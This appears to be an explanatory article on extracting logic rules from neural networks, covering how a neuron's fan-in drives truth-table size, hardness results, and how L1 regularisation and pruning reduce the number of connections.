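# Limiting the inputs to each neuron so that logic rules can be extracted: L1 regularisation and iterative pruning

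## What is a neuron's fan-in, and how can a neuron be read as a logic rule?

Rule extraction is a field of machine learning that aims to turn a trained neural network into logic rules a person can read. A neural network computes its answers by arithmetic on a large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the answers fit a collection of examples. Such networks often predict well, but a reader cannot tell from the numbers why one patient gets a referral and another does not. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 132 extraction methods in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* and called this opacity a serious issue wherever a person is liable for the decision, as in health care or law.

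One long-standing approach is to translate the network into logic rules one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a small unit that does one step of the arithmetic. This is practical only for neurons with few inputs, but in many ordinary networks a neuron takes an input from every neuron in the previous layer. Researchers therefore remove most of the connections first. They usually combine L1 regularisation, a penalty during training that pushes weights towards zero, with iterative pruning, which means repeatedly deleting a few of the weakest connections and retraining the network.

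### A neuron and its fan-in

A neuron receives numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from the data or from other neurons. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In work on rule extraction, σ is often the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, large positive totals give values near 1, and large negative totals give values near 0.

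An alternative is the step function, which outputs 1 for a positive total and 0 otherwise. Its outputs are already truth values, which suits logic, but it is hard to train with gradient descent. This standard training method adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so a small adjustment usually changes nothing, and the method can't tell which direction to take. In AIhub's *TELL* (2025), the researcher Alessio Ragno presents a network layer that converts directly into logic, and he replaces the step function with a sigmoid for this reason.

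The fan-in of a neuron, written k, is the number of its input connections with nonzero weights, not counting the bias. An input with zero weight has no effect on the neuron, so a neuron with 100 input connections, 97 of them with zero weight, has a fan-in of 3. A weight of 0.001 still counts, even if it never visibly changes the output. This is one reason why shrinking the weights is not enough and connections have to be deleted.

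### From weights to a rule

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, "fever" and "cough", each 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 if not. Both weights are 4 and the bias is −6. The total is −6 for a patient with neither symptom, 4 − 6 = −2 for a patient with one, and 8 − 6 = 2 for a patient with both. The table lists the sigmoid of each total for this neuron and for one with the same weights but a bias of −2.

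| Fever | Cough | Total (bias −6) | Sigmoid | Rounded | Total (bias −2) | Sigmoid | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 1 |

After rounding, the first neuron outputs 1 only for a patient with both symptoms, so it computes "fever AND cough". The second neuron, which differs only in its bias, computes "fever OR cough".

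The two symptom columns and a column of rounded outputs make up a truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs. A function whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1, like the two here, is a Boolean function. Rounding the outputs in this way is called booleanisation. *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2020), where FOL stands for first-order logic, applies it to every neuron, replacing each output with the closest integer, which for a sigmoid can only be 0 or 1. When the inputs are also 0 or 1, the rule depends only on the signs of the totals. So weights of 8 and 8 with a bias of −12 give AND again, with outputs of 0.018 and 0.982 where the original neuron has 0.119 and 0.881.

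The rule has one term for each row with output 1. Each term joins the inputs by AND, with NOT in front of every input that is 0 in that row, and the rule joins the terms by OR. An input or its negation is called a literal, and an OR of ANDs of literals is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The AND neuron has one row with output 1, so its rule is "fever AND cough". The OR neuron has three, so its rule is "(NOT fever AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT cough) OR (fever AND cough)". That simplifies to "fever OR cough", the same function with two literals instead of six. Negations that remain after simplification typically come from negative weights. For example, with a weight of 4 for fever, a weight of −4 for cough and a bias of −2, only a patient with a fever and no cough produces a positive total, so the rule is "fever AND NOT cough".

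Ragno works through a neuron with a fan-in of 3, weights 5, 2 and 2, and a bias of −2.5. The first input alone brings the total to 2.5. The second and third together bring it to 1.5, but either of them alone leaves it at −0.5. The rule is therefore "x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)". Ragno finds this rule without the full truth table. Because all the weights are positive, switching an input on can never lower the output, so it is enough to look for sets of weights that add up to more than 2.5, starting from the largest weight.

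A single neuron cannot compute some Boolean functions. Suppose a neuron had to output 1 only for patients with exactly one of the two symptoms. Then w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is also positive. The output must be 0 for a patient with neither symptom, so b is zero or negative. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so it is positive and the neuron wrongly outputs 1 for a patient with both symptoms. Computing such a function takes at least one more layer of neurons, and its rule is obtained by substituting the earlier neurons' rules into the last neuron's rule.

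Booleanisation can cause errors when one neuron's rule is substituted into the next. In an example network from Ciravegna and colleagues, one neuron outputs 0.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 for its four rows, and rounding turns the last three into 1. In the third row, the next neuron receives 0.6, but the next rule receives 1. Suppose two earlier neurons each send 0.7 to the AND neuron above. Its total is 2.8 + 2.8 − 6 = −0.4, the sigmoid is 0.40, and the rounded output is 0. The extracted rule rounds both inputs to 1 first, so it gives 1.

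How often this happens depends on how close the neurons' outputs stay to 0 and 1. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik identified two assumptions behind almost every extraction method, one of which is that a trained unit is always either on or off and can therefore stand for a Boolean rule. They found that this held in their own trained networks, but they had built those networks from biologists' rules before training, and they conceded that randomly configured networks violate the assumptions. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (2017), González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz likewise warn that not every network can be given on/off neurons and keep its original accuracy.

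### Inputs that have names

Towell and Shavlik's other assumption is that training does not significantly shift the meaning of the units. This matters because a rule gets all of its meaning from the labels on its inputs. A doctor can make sense of "Fever AND cough", but "Pixel 3,107 AND NOT pixel 512" explains nothing, even though it is an equally valid Boolean function. The same is true of a rule about hidden neurons that nobody has managed to name.

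Ciravegna and colleagues deal with this by placing the network they want to read on top of an image classifier. Its inputs are the classifier's output classes, so a rule can take the form "man only if also hand, body and head". The rule doesn't include pixels or explain how the classifier recognises a hand. In a later paper, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2021) call for a language of explanation that is formal enough for a machine to implement and accessible to a wide audience. Named on/off concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT are about the simplest language that meets both requirements.

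Much real data is numerical and must first be converted into true-or-false inputs. Ciatto and colleagues describe the general method of treating each comparison as a proposition. For example, "temperature above 38 °C" is either true or false, so it can serve as an input. A quantity with several meaningful ranges is usually divided into bins, each with its own input. A blood-pressure reading might become five inputs, from "very low" to "very high", of which exactly one is on. A variable with unordered categories, such as blood group, is converted in the same way.

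Binning loses information about how close two measurements are. The network receives identical inputs for patients at opposite ends of one bin, but entirely different inputs for patients just either side of a cut-off. González and colleagues consider it even harder to meet the requirement for inputs that convert without losing information than the one for on/off neurons. Binning also turns one measurement into several inputs, so it can raise the fan-in that pruning must later reduce.

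### Opening the network, or only querying it

Everything so far assumes access to the weights. Ciatto and colleagues call a method decompositional if it inspects the model's internal parameters, and pedagogical if it needs only the outputs. Nearly half of the 132 methods in their survey are pedagogical. Plainer names for the two approaches are "per-neuron" and "black-box" extraction, although a decompositional method need not explain every neuron. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025), for example, picks out the neurons that contribute most to a given class, finds an activation cut-off for each, and builds rules from those on/off conditions. González and colleagues add a third label, eclectic, for methods that fall in between.

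*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, the classic black-box method. TREPAN builds a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no questions that ends in a class. It learns from the network's answers rather than the correct answers in the data, which an ordinary tree-learning program would use. When few training cases reach the lower parts of the tree, TREPAN generates more and has the network classify them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. TREPAN never uses the network's weights, so it works equally well on a model that has no neurons.

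Fan-in directly matters only when rules are extracted from each neuron separately, because each added input doubles the length of the neuron's truth table. TREPAN's workload does not depend on how many inputs each hidden neuron has. However, its tree maps the network's inputs directly to the output, so it does not explain what the hidden neurons do.

### Accuracy, fidelity and rule complexity

Craven and Shavlik judged their trees by three measures that later studies also use, with variations. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the extracted rule classifies correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the rule gives the same answer as the network it came from. Rule complexity is the size of the rule, used as a stand-in because how easily a person can follow the rule is much harder to measure.

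A tree's fidelity to the network can be higher or lower than its accuracy. On a heart-disease data set, TREPAN's trees were right on 81.8% of test examples and agreed with the network on 94.1%. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the trees were right on 87.6% and agreed with the network on only 85.7%, while the network was right on 90.6%. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever tree and network disagree, so these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the test examples. Those cases are useful to someone who wants a good promoter detector, but they are errors if the tree is meant to show what the network does.

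The right measure depends on the purpose, and researchers have not always kept the purposes separate. According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, compared results on predictive performance and ignored fidelity, the rules' agreement with the model. The two measures are the same when the model makes no errors, as in the work of González and colleagues, who trained networks until they reproduced known Boolean functions perfectly.

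Complexity figures from different studies cannot be compared directly, because studies count complexity in different ways. Craven and Shavlik counted both the questions in a tree and the symbols inside those questions. On a data set of votes in the US Congress, TREPAN's trees averaged fewer questions than those of C4.5, a standard tree-learning program (11.2 against 20.1), but slightly more symbols (20.8 against 20.1). This is because TREPAN's trees can contain compound questions. For example, "are at least two of these three conditions true?" counts as one question and three symbols, and would take six literals in DNF. González and colleagues instead count expressions and terms.

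A short rule can be very unfaithful to a neuron, and its accuracy may not reveal this. Suppose Ragno's neuron decides on referrals with the rule "positive test OR (fever AND cough)", and we shorten the rule from three literals to one, "positive test". The two rules differ on only one of the eight possible combinations of inputs, a fever and a cough with a negative test, so the short rule's fidelity is 87.5% if all combinations are equally common. But suppose that among 100 real patients, 20 have a positive test, 50 have a negative test with both fever and cough, and 30 have a negative test and at most one symptom. The neuron refers 70 patients and the short rule refers 20, so they agree on only 50 of the 100. If only the patients with a positive test were ill, the short rule would have an accuracy of 100%, but anyone who took it as a description of the neuron would not learn that the neuron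 refers 50 healthy people.

A rule can also score well simply because the neuron's output rarely changes. A neuron that computes the AND of ten inputs outputs 0 on 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, so the rule "always 0" matches it on 99.9% of them but misses the only combination where it outputs 1. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter standard than a percentage. It treats a rule as a statement of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one", which is true only if it holds for every input. A complete truth table meets that standard for a single booleanised neuron with on/off inputs because it includes every combination, whereas a fidelity score on a test set covers only the examples in that set.

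## Why does rule extraction become intractable as fan-in grows?

The truth table of a neuron with a fan-in of k has 2^k rows. As k grows, there are more rows to list, the extracted rule gets longer, and substituting one neuron's rule into another's produces a larger formula.

### Rows to list and terms to read

| Fan-in k | Rows in the truth table | Most AND-terms the shortest DNF can need |
|---|---|---|
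| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.0 × 10^29 |

A computer that works out a billion rows per second needs about a millisecond for the 20-input table and about 40 trillion years for the 100-input one. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more inputs in the same time.

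The last column shows that a rule can be unreadable even when the table takes only a millisecond to compute. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) gives a small example of a neuron with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 that outputs 1 when the total reaches 0.8. No single input is enough and any two are, so the rule in DNF has ten terms, one for each pair of inputs, and no shorter DNF exists. For a 20-input neuron with equal weights that needs ten inputs to be on, the rule has 184,756 terms of ten literals each.

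The shortest DNF for a neuron with k inputs never needs more than C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) terms, the number of ways to choose half of the inputs, rounding down. We can treat all the weights as positive, because we can swap an input with a negative weight for its negation and adjust the bias. Each term is then a minimal set of inputs that switches the neuron on, meaning a set that stops being enough if we remove any member. One minimal set never contains another, so by Sperner's theorem there can be at most C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) of them.

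Fan-in sets this ceiling, but many neurons have weights that keep them far below it. The AND of 20 inputs, for example, is a single term. Liu and colleagues also describe a six-input neuron with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 1. Its DNF has four terms and twelve literals, which nesting reduces to six literals: "x₁ AND x₂ AND (x₃ OR x₄ OR x₅ OR x₆)".

Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) measured this for trained neurons in *TT-SPARSE*. They trained networks with a fixed fan-in per neuron on 28 data sets, with five random starts each. They listed the truth table of every neuron whose output was not constant and shortened the rule with the standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which merges terms that differ in one input. For example, "fever AND cough" and "fever AND NOT cough" become "fever". The table gives the averages per neuron.

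| Fan-in | Literals | Terms | Worst case, terms | Literals, with don't-care rows | Terms, with don't-care rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.20 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 1.59 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.33 | 6 | 3.40 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 3.63 | 10 | 5.06 | 2.22 |
| 6 | 19.24 | 5.65 | 20 | 7.13 | 2.77 |

The neurons use far fewer terms than the worst case allows, averaging 5.65 against 20 at a fan-in of 6. A two-input neuron that depends on both inputs has a rule of two literals, so an average of 1.73 literals means that about 27% of the two-input neurons depend on only one input. The number of literals still grows almost exponentially. It multiplies by between 1.7 and 1.9 with each added input, only slightly slower than the truth table, which doubles.

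### Rows that never occur

The two right-hand columns grow more slowly because they leave the outputs of some truth-table rows unspecified. Suppose a neuron computes the AND of "temperature above 38 °C" and "temperature above 39 °C". No patient can be above 39 °C without being above 38 °C, so the row where only the second input is true is a don't-care row, meaning we can choose its output. If we set it to 1, the output equals the second input in every row, and the rule shortens to "temperature above 39 °C", half its original length. Binned measurements produce many don't-care rows. If a neuron's inputs are the five blood-pressure bins, of which exactly one is on, only 5 of its 32 rows can occur.

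Soegeng and colleagues use a broader definition of don't-care rows, which covers every combination absent from the training data, including possible ones. For example, the training data for the neuron that refers patients on "positive test OR (fever AND cough)" might include no patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test. The algorithm would then treat that row as a don't-care row and shorten the rule to "positive test", so the rule would fail to refer such a patient even though the neuron would.

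So the shortened rule is certain to match the neuron only on input combinations that appear in the training data. Soegeng and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may generalise better, but any such gain would be in accuracy, not in fidelity to the network. Zhou (2004) argues in *Rule Extraction* that, of the two, only accuracy matters when the aim is a good classifier, and only fidelity when the aim is to understand the network.

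As fan-in grows, don't-care rows come to fill most of the table. With 1,000 training examples, at least 24 of the 1,024 rows in a ten-input table (about 2%) match no example. In a 20-input table, at least 99.9% of rows match none, so the shortening algorithm, rather than the neuron, sets the output of nearly every row.

### Substituting one neuron's rule into the next

Suppose every neuron has a fan-in of q and the network has L layers. The output neuron depends on q neurons, each of which depends on q more, so the output can depend on as many as q^L inputs. With q = 5 and L = 3, that is 125 inputs. Building a separate truth table for each neuron is still manageable, since 31 neurons with 32 rows each make 992 rows. A single truth table from the 125 inputs to the output would have more than 10^37 rows.

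Hidden neurons usually don't have meaningful names, so a reader can't stop at the 31 small rules and needs a rule in terms of the original inputs. Substituting the small rules into one another can make this rule very long. For example, an output neuron might compute the AND of three hidden neurons, each of which is the OR of three inputs. The combined rule has nine literals when written with nested brackets. Converting it to DNF means picking one input from each bracket in every possible way, which gives 27 terms and 81 literals. With a fan-in of 5, the same construction goes from 25 literals to 15,625.

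Nested brackets don't always keep the rule short either. A neuron that needs at least two of its three inputs has the rule "(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)", in which every input appears twice. If A, B and C are themselves neurons, substituting their rules writes each one out twice. Three layers of such neurons produce a formula with 216 literals for only 27 inputs.

### Hardness results

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could avoid this much computation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual instances may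 be easy.

The usual starting point is a 1996 workshop paper by Golea. According to Zhou's summary, it found that in many cases extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard, and so is extracting them directly from the data. Training a network first would therefore not avoid the difficulty. Zhou does not specify the kinds of network or rule, but later theorems are more precise.

Liu and colleagues prove two hardness results about a simple question, whether any input makes a network output 1. Answering it is NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The proof converts 3SAT, an NP-hard problem, into a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ OR NOT x₃ OR x₄", each with at most three literals, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one hidden neuron per clause, and the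 output neuron switches on only if every hidden neuron is on.

The result also applies to rule extraction because it is easy to check whether any input makes a DNF rule true. Any term that doesn't contradict itself describes such an input. A fast method for turning networks into DNF would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

The hidden neurons in this proof have a fan-in of at most 3. Only the output neuron has many inputs, and a tree of two-input AND neurons could replace it. So the problem stays NP-hard even when no neuron has more than three inputs. Limiting fan-in makes it quick to extract a rule from each neuron, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the network as a whole.

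The other theorem allows only two hidden neurons but lets them have many inputs and large weights. Both neurons have the same integer weights, with thresholds of b and b + 1, and the output is 1 only if the first is on and the second is off. That happens exactly when the weights of the active inputs add up to b. Deciding whether any input makes the output 1 therefore means deciding whether some of the weights add up to exactly b, which is another classic NP-hard problem.

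Liu and colleagues' question is easy to answer for a single neuron by switching on every input with a positive weight, switching off the rest, and checking whether the total reaches the threshold. It is harder to rewrite the neuron in a form that makes more difficult questions easy to answer. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) use ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the inputs in a fixed order and whose branches can merge. They cite a proof that converting a neuron into such a diagram is NP-hard. The general method they describe guarantees a diagram with on the order of 2^(k/2) nodes for k inputs. That is about a thousand nodes for 20 inputs, far fewer than the million rows of a truth table, but about 10^15 for 100 inputs.

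Checking a rule that has already been found is also hard. According to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, deciding whether a rule holds for a network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a false rule, but no known method is always fast at finding one or showing that none exists. The theorem covers networks of on/off neurons and networks of ReLU neurons, which output 0 for a negative total and the total itself otherwise. For ordinary rules, the on/off proof puts a hard problem in the rule's condition and works with any network, so it shows only that complicated rules are hard to check. The ReLU proof builds the problem into the network, which makes it more worrying for rule extraction.

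Finding the *shortest* rule is also a problem, because finding the shortest DNF for an arbitrary truth table is NP-hard even relative to the length of the table. A single threshold neuron is an exception, since its shortest DNF is the list of its minimal sets. But if the table has don't-care rows, their outputs can be chosen freely, and finding the shortest DNF again requires a search over those choices.

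### Ways to cope with a large fan-in

One way to avoid the full table is to search only for short terms. Fu's Subset algorithm of 1991 looks for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch a neuron on, and limits their size to keep the search small. For 100 inputs, there are 166,750 combinations of at most three, compared with 10^30 rows in the full table. However, the search misses every longer term. Liu and colleagues apply such a cap to a neuron with weights 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 10. With at most three literals per term, the rule leaves out "x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄ AND x₅", which also reaches 10, so it is wrong on one row in 32. For a neuron that needs any four of its 100 inputs, a search with the same cap finds no terms at all, and the extracted rule is "always 0".

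The cap can work well on real data. Liu and colleagues trained networks on how 232 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues. With terms of at most three literals, they extracted a four-literal rule that identified the members' party with 98.3% accuracy. A four-literal rule for edible mushrooms reached 99.7%. They measured both accuracies on the training records. The mushroom rule also depended on when training stopped. When they trained one network to a much smaller error, the extracted rule had more than 20 literals despite the cap.

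Another approach is to use a more compact rule language. An M-of-N rule has the form "at least M of these N conditions are true", so "at least 10 of these 20" replaces 184,756 terms. Liu and colleagues give a quick test for whether such a rule is exact when all weights are positive. The M smallest weights must together reach the threshold, and the M − 1 largest must together fall short of it. Most trained neurons have less regular weights, so Towell and Shavlik's 1993 method groups weights of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average, which loses some fidelity to the original neuron.

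Alexander and Mozer measure the error this kind of replacement introduces. They find the idealised rule whose weights are closest to the neuron's, then divide the squared distance between the two sets of weights by the squared length of the neuron's weight vector. Ignoring the bias, replacing the weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 with five weights of 0.44 gives an error of 1.2%. Replacing the weights 5, 2 and 2 with three weights of 3 gives an error of 18%, and no M-of-N rule over those three inputs matches that neuron's rule, "x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)".

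A single irrelevant input can prevent an algorithm from finding a compact rule. Liu and colleagues consider a neuron with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. Any three of the first six inputs reach the threshold, no two do, and the seventh never changes the outcome, so the correct rule is "at least 3 of the first 6". But their basic algorithm tests for a rule of this form over all seven inputs, finds none, and instead produces a nested formula of 34 literals. Removing the seventh connection beforehand would have let it find the compact rule.

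Another option is to list only the rows that occur in the data. The table then has at most as many rows as there are training examples, whatever the fan-in. This treats every combination absent from the data as a don't-care, so the table doesn't describe the neuron's behaviour on new combinations. At a fan-in of 100, this is close to black-box extraction, because the method learns from only a sample of the neuron's outputs.

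Finally, dynamic programming exploits the fact that a threshold neuron depends only on a running total. Many different input combinations lead to the same total, so an algorithm can handle them together. Liu and colleagues use this to compute how often a neuron outputs 1. Let T(i, s) be the probability that the inputs from number i onwards contribute at least s, and let pᵢ be the probability that input i is on. Then

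T(i, s) = pᵢ · T(i + 1, s − wᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · T(i + 1, s)

because input i is either on, leaving s − wᵢ for the others to supply, or off, leaving all of s. For a neuron with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, a threshold of 4 and inputs that are each on half the time, the answer is 9/16. It rises to 7/8 if the first input is on and falls to 1/4 if it is off. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 1,000, the algorithm fills in at most 100,000 values.

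The calculation produces probabilities, which show how much an input matters but not the exact conditions under which the neuron switches on. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, which symptoms, for example, are not. It needs positive integer weights, so trained weights must be rounded. The amount of computation grows quickly as hidden neurons are added, because the table must track a running total for each of them. With 100 inputs, two hidden neurons with thresholds of 1,000 require up to 100 million values.

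Shi and colleagues use running totals to build an exact decision diagram of the rounded neuron. The diagram's size grows in proportion to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute weights and threshold. This let them handle neurons with hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens in earlier work. A computer can query the diagram, for instance to find the smallest number of inputs that must flip to reverse a decision, but a diagram with 100,000 nodes is too large for a person to read. Joining the neurons' diagrams may also produce a circuit that is again intractable.

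### How small is small enough for a reader?

Some researchers suggest a fan-in of 2 to 9, citing research on memory. A 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller estimated that a person can hold about seven items in working memory, plus or minus two, which gives the upper limit of 9. The lower limit of 2 is the smallest number of inputs a neuron can combine and does not come from the memory research.

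Miller's limit is weak support for limiting inputs, because it concerns what people hold in their heads, whereas a reader can keep a rule on the page. An item can also be a whole chunk, as Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. For example, "CIAFBINSA" is nine letters but only three familiar agencies. Above all, the number of inputs is a poor guide to the length of the rule. "At least 5 of these 9" is easy to grasp, but writing it in DNF takes 126 terms and 630 literals. If the growth that Soegeng and colleagues measured up to a fan-in of 6 continued, an average nine-input neuron would need more than 100 literals, or about 20 with don't-care rows.

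Soegeng and colleagues prefer to limit the rules themselves. Citing Lage and colleagues, they write that rule sets become "functionally unintelligible" above a complexity of 50, which they count as the total number of literals in the whole model. At a fan-in of 6, 50 literals would cover about seven average neurons with don't-care rows and only two without them.

Lage and colleagues' experiments don't establish a limit of 50 literals. They asked online participants to apply written rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody had prior knowledge of the subject. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's conclusion had 2 or 5 terms. The largest sets therefore had 50 terms in their conclusions, which may be where that figure comes from. But those terms are not literals in a rule's conditions, and the study didn't test larger rule sets, so it couldn't show that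 understanding breaks down beyond 50.

The results suggest that people slow down gradually as explanations get longer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a fuller account of the work by the same team, reports that each extra line added about one second to the response time and each extra term in the conclusions added about two. Neither had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. These results may understate the difficulty, because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed and the analysis excluded everyone who failed the practice questions. Of the 300 people recruited to test the effect of length, 128 remained.

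New concepts slowed readers more than length did. Each additional intermediate concept, such as a named combination of symptoms that other lines referred to, added about six seconds. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out these combinations inline instead of defining them separately. The team had expected the opposite and suggested that separate definitions might make the rules harder to scan. Rules read layer by layer from a network have this form, since each hidden neuron is a separately defined concept, so they may be slow to read even if each neuron's rule is small.

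## How does an L1 penalty remove connections?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, L, which is a number that measures the network's errors on the training examples. The loss alone rarely drives a weight to exactly zero, because even a useless input usually happens to correlate slightly with the right answers. L1 regularisation therefore adds a second term, so that training minimises

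L + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

The sum covers all m weights in the network, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 3 and a weight of −3 each add 3λ. The sum usually leaves out the biases, which don't count towards fan-in. Another reason to leave them out is that penalising them can make the network fit the data too poorly (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the ℓ1 Regularization*).

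### Why the absolute value gives exact zeros

Consider a single weight w, and suppose that the loss alone would be lowest at w = a. If the loss is ½(w − a)², training with the penalty minimises

½(w − a)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − a + λ, which is zero at w = a − λ. That solution is positive only if a is greater than λ. For negative w, the slope is w − a − λ, which is zero at w = a + λ, and that solution is negative only if a is less than −λ. If a lies anywhere from −λ to λ, neither solution exists. The expression then rises in both directions from w = 0, so its minimum is exactly there. One formula, known as soft-thresholding, covers all three cases:

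w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

A common alternative is the squared penalty (λ/2)w², also called L2 regularisation or weight decay. With this penalty, setting the slope to zero gives w − a + λw = 0, so w = a/(1 + λ), which is zero only when a is zero. The table compares the two penalties for λ = 0.5.

| Best weight without a penalty (a) | With the L1 penalty | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
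| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

The squared penalty pushes a weight toward zero with strength λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so even a tiny benefit to the loss is enough to keep the weight from reaching zero. The L1 penalty pushes with strength λ however small the weight becomes, so a connection remains only if strengthening it from zero would reduce the loss at a rate of more than λ per unit of weight.

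Shen and colleagues prove a similar condition for whole networks with a smooth loss. It applies at any local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the penalised loss. At such a point, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight has size exactly λ if the weight is nonzero and at most λ if it is zero.

### Reaching zero during training

Ordinary gradient descent tends to leave weights near zero instead of at zero. At each step, it moves a weight by the slope of the penalised loss times a small number called the learning rate. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, λ is 0.5, and a weight of 0.03 belongs to an irrelevant input, so the slope of the loss without the penalty is zero. The penalty moves the weight by 0.05, which takes it past zero to −0.02. The next step takes it back to 0.03, and it keeps alternating. A lower learning rate makes the swings smaller but doesn't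 end them, so a neuron with 100 such weights still has a fan-in of 100.

One remedy, called proximal gradient descent, is to split each step in two. The first half moves the weight according to the loss alone, and the second soft-thresholds the result, with the learning rate times λ as the threshold. In the example the threshold is 0.05, so the weight of 0.03 becomes exactly 0. The weight can become nonzero again if the connection turns out to be useful. If the slope of the loss later becomes −0.8, the first half of the step moves the weight to 0.08 and the second reduces it to 0.03. Shen and colleagues use this method in all their L1 experiments.

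A simpler method is to train the network as usual and then set every weight below a cut-off, such as 0.01, to zero, but this can change a neuron's output because small weights add up. If 50 inputs with weights of 0.009 are all on, they contribute 0.45 to the neuron's total. Deleting them would lower a total of 0.3 to -0.15, which could flip the neuron's rounded output.

### Choosing λ

If λ is too small, most connections remain and the truth tables stay too long to list. If it is far too large, every weight goes to zero and the network gives every patient the same answer, which depends only on the biases.

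The usual approach is to train networks with several values of λ and keep the value whose network predicts best on data held back from training. In *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation* (2020), Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for networks that they later turned into logic rules. However, the λ that gives the best predictions may leave more connections than a reader can follow.

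Shen and colleagues instead search for a λ that leaves a chosen number of nonzero weights. They start with one value that leaves too many and another that leaves too few, then repeatedly train the network with a value in between. Each new value is the median of the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, using only the slopes that lie between the two current bounds. They trained a network that recognises handwritten digits 5 or 6 times to find λ, and 9 to 15 times when each layer had its own λ.

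The digit network has 687,392 weights. The table shows its results on 10,000 test images.

| Penalty | λ | Nonzero weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 99.30% |
| Squared | 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 99.38% |
| Squared | 10⁻² | 100% | 98.07% |
| L1 | 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.55% | 99.13% |
| L1 | 6.82 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.28% | 99.21% |

With the larger λ, L1 removed almost 93% of the weights, and the network made 17 more errors than the best one trained with a squared penalty. The stronger squared penalty lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and set no weights to zero. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point probably mean little, since the sparser of the two L1 networks was also the more accurate. On a smaller task, predicting the next value of a time series from six earlier ones, L1 kept 7.88% of the weights and had about the same test error as the best squared penalty (0.0143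 against 0.0144).

These experiments show that L1 can easily remove many connections from a deep network, but they don't test whether the remaining network is readable. The inputs were pixels and measurements instead of named on/off concepts, and nobody extracted rules.

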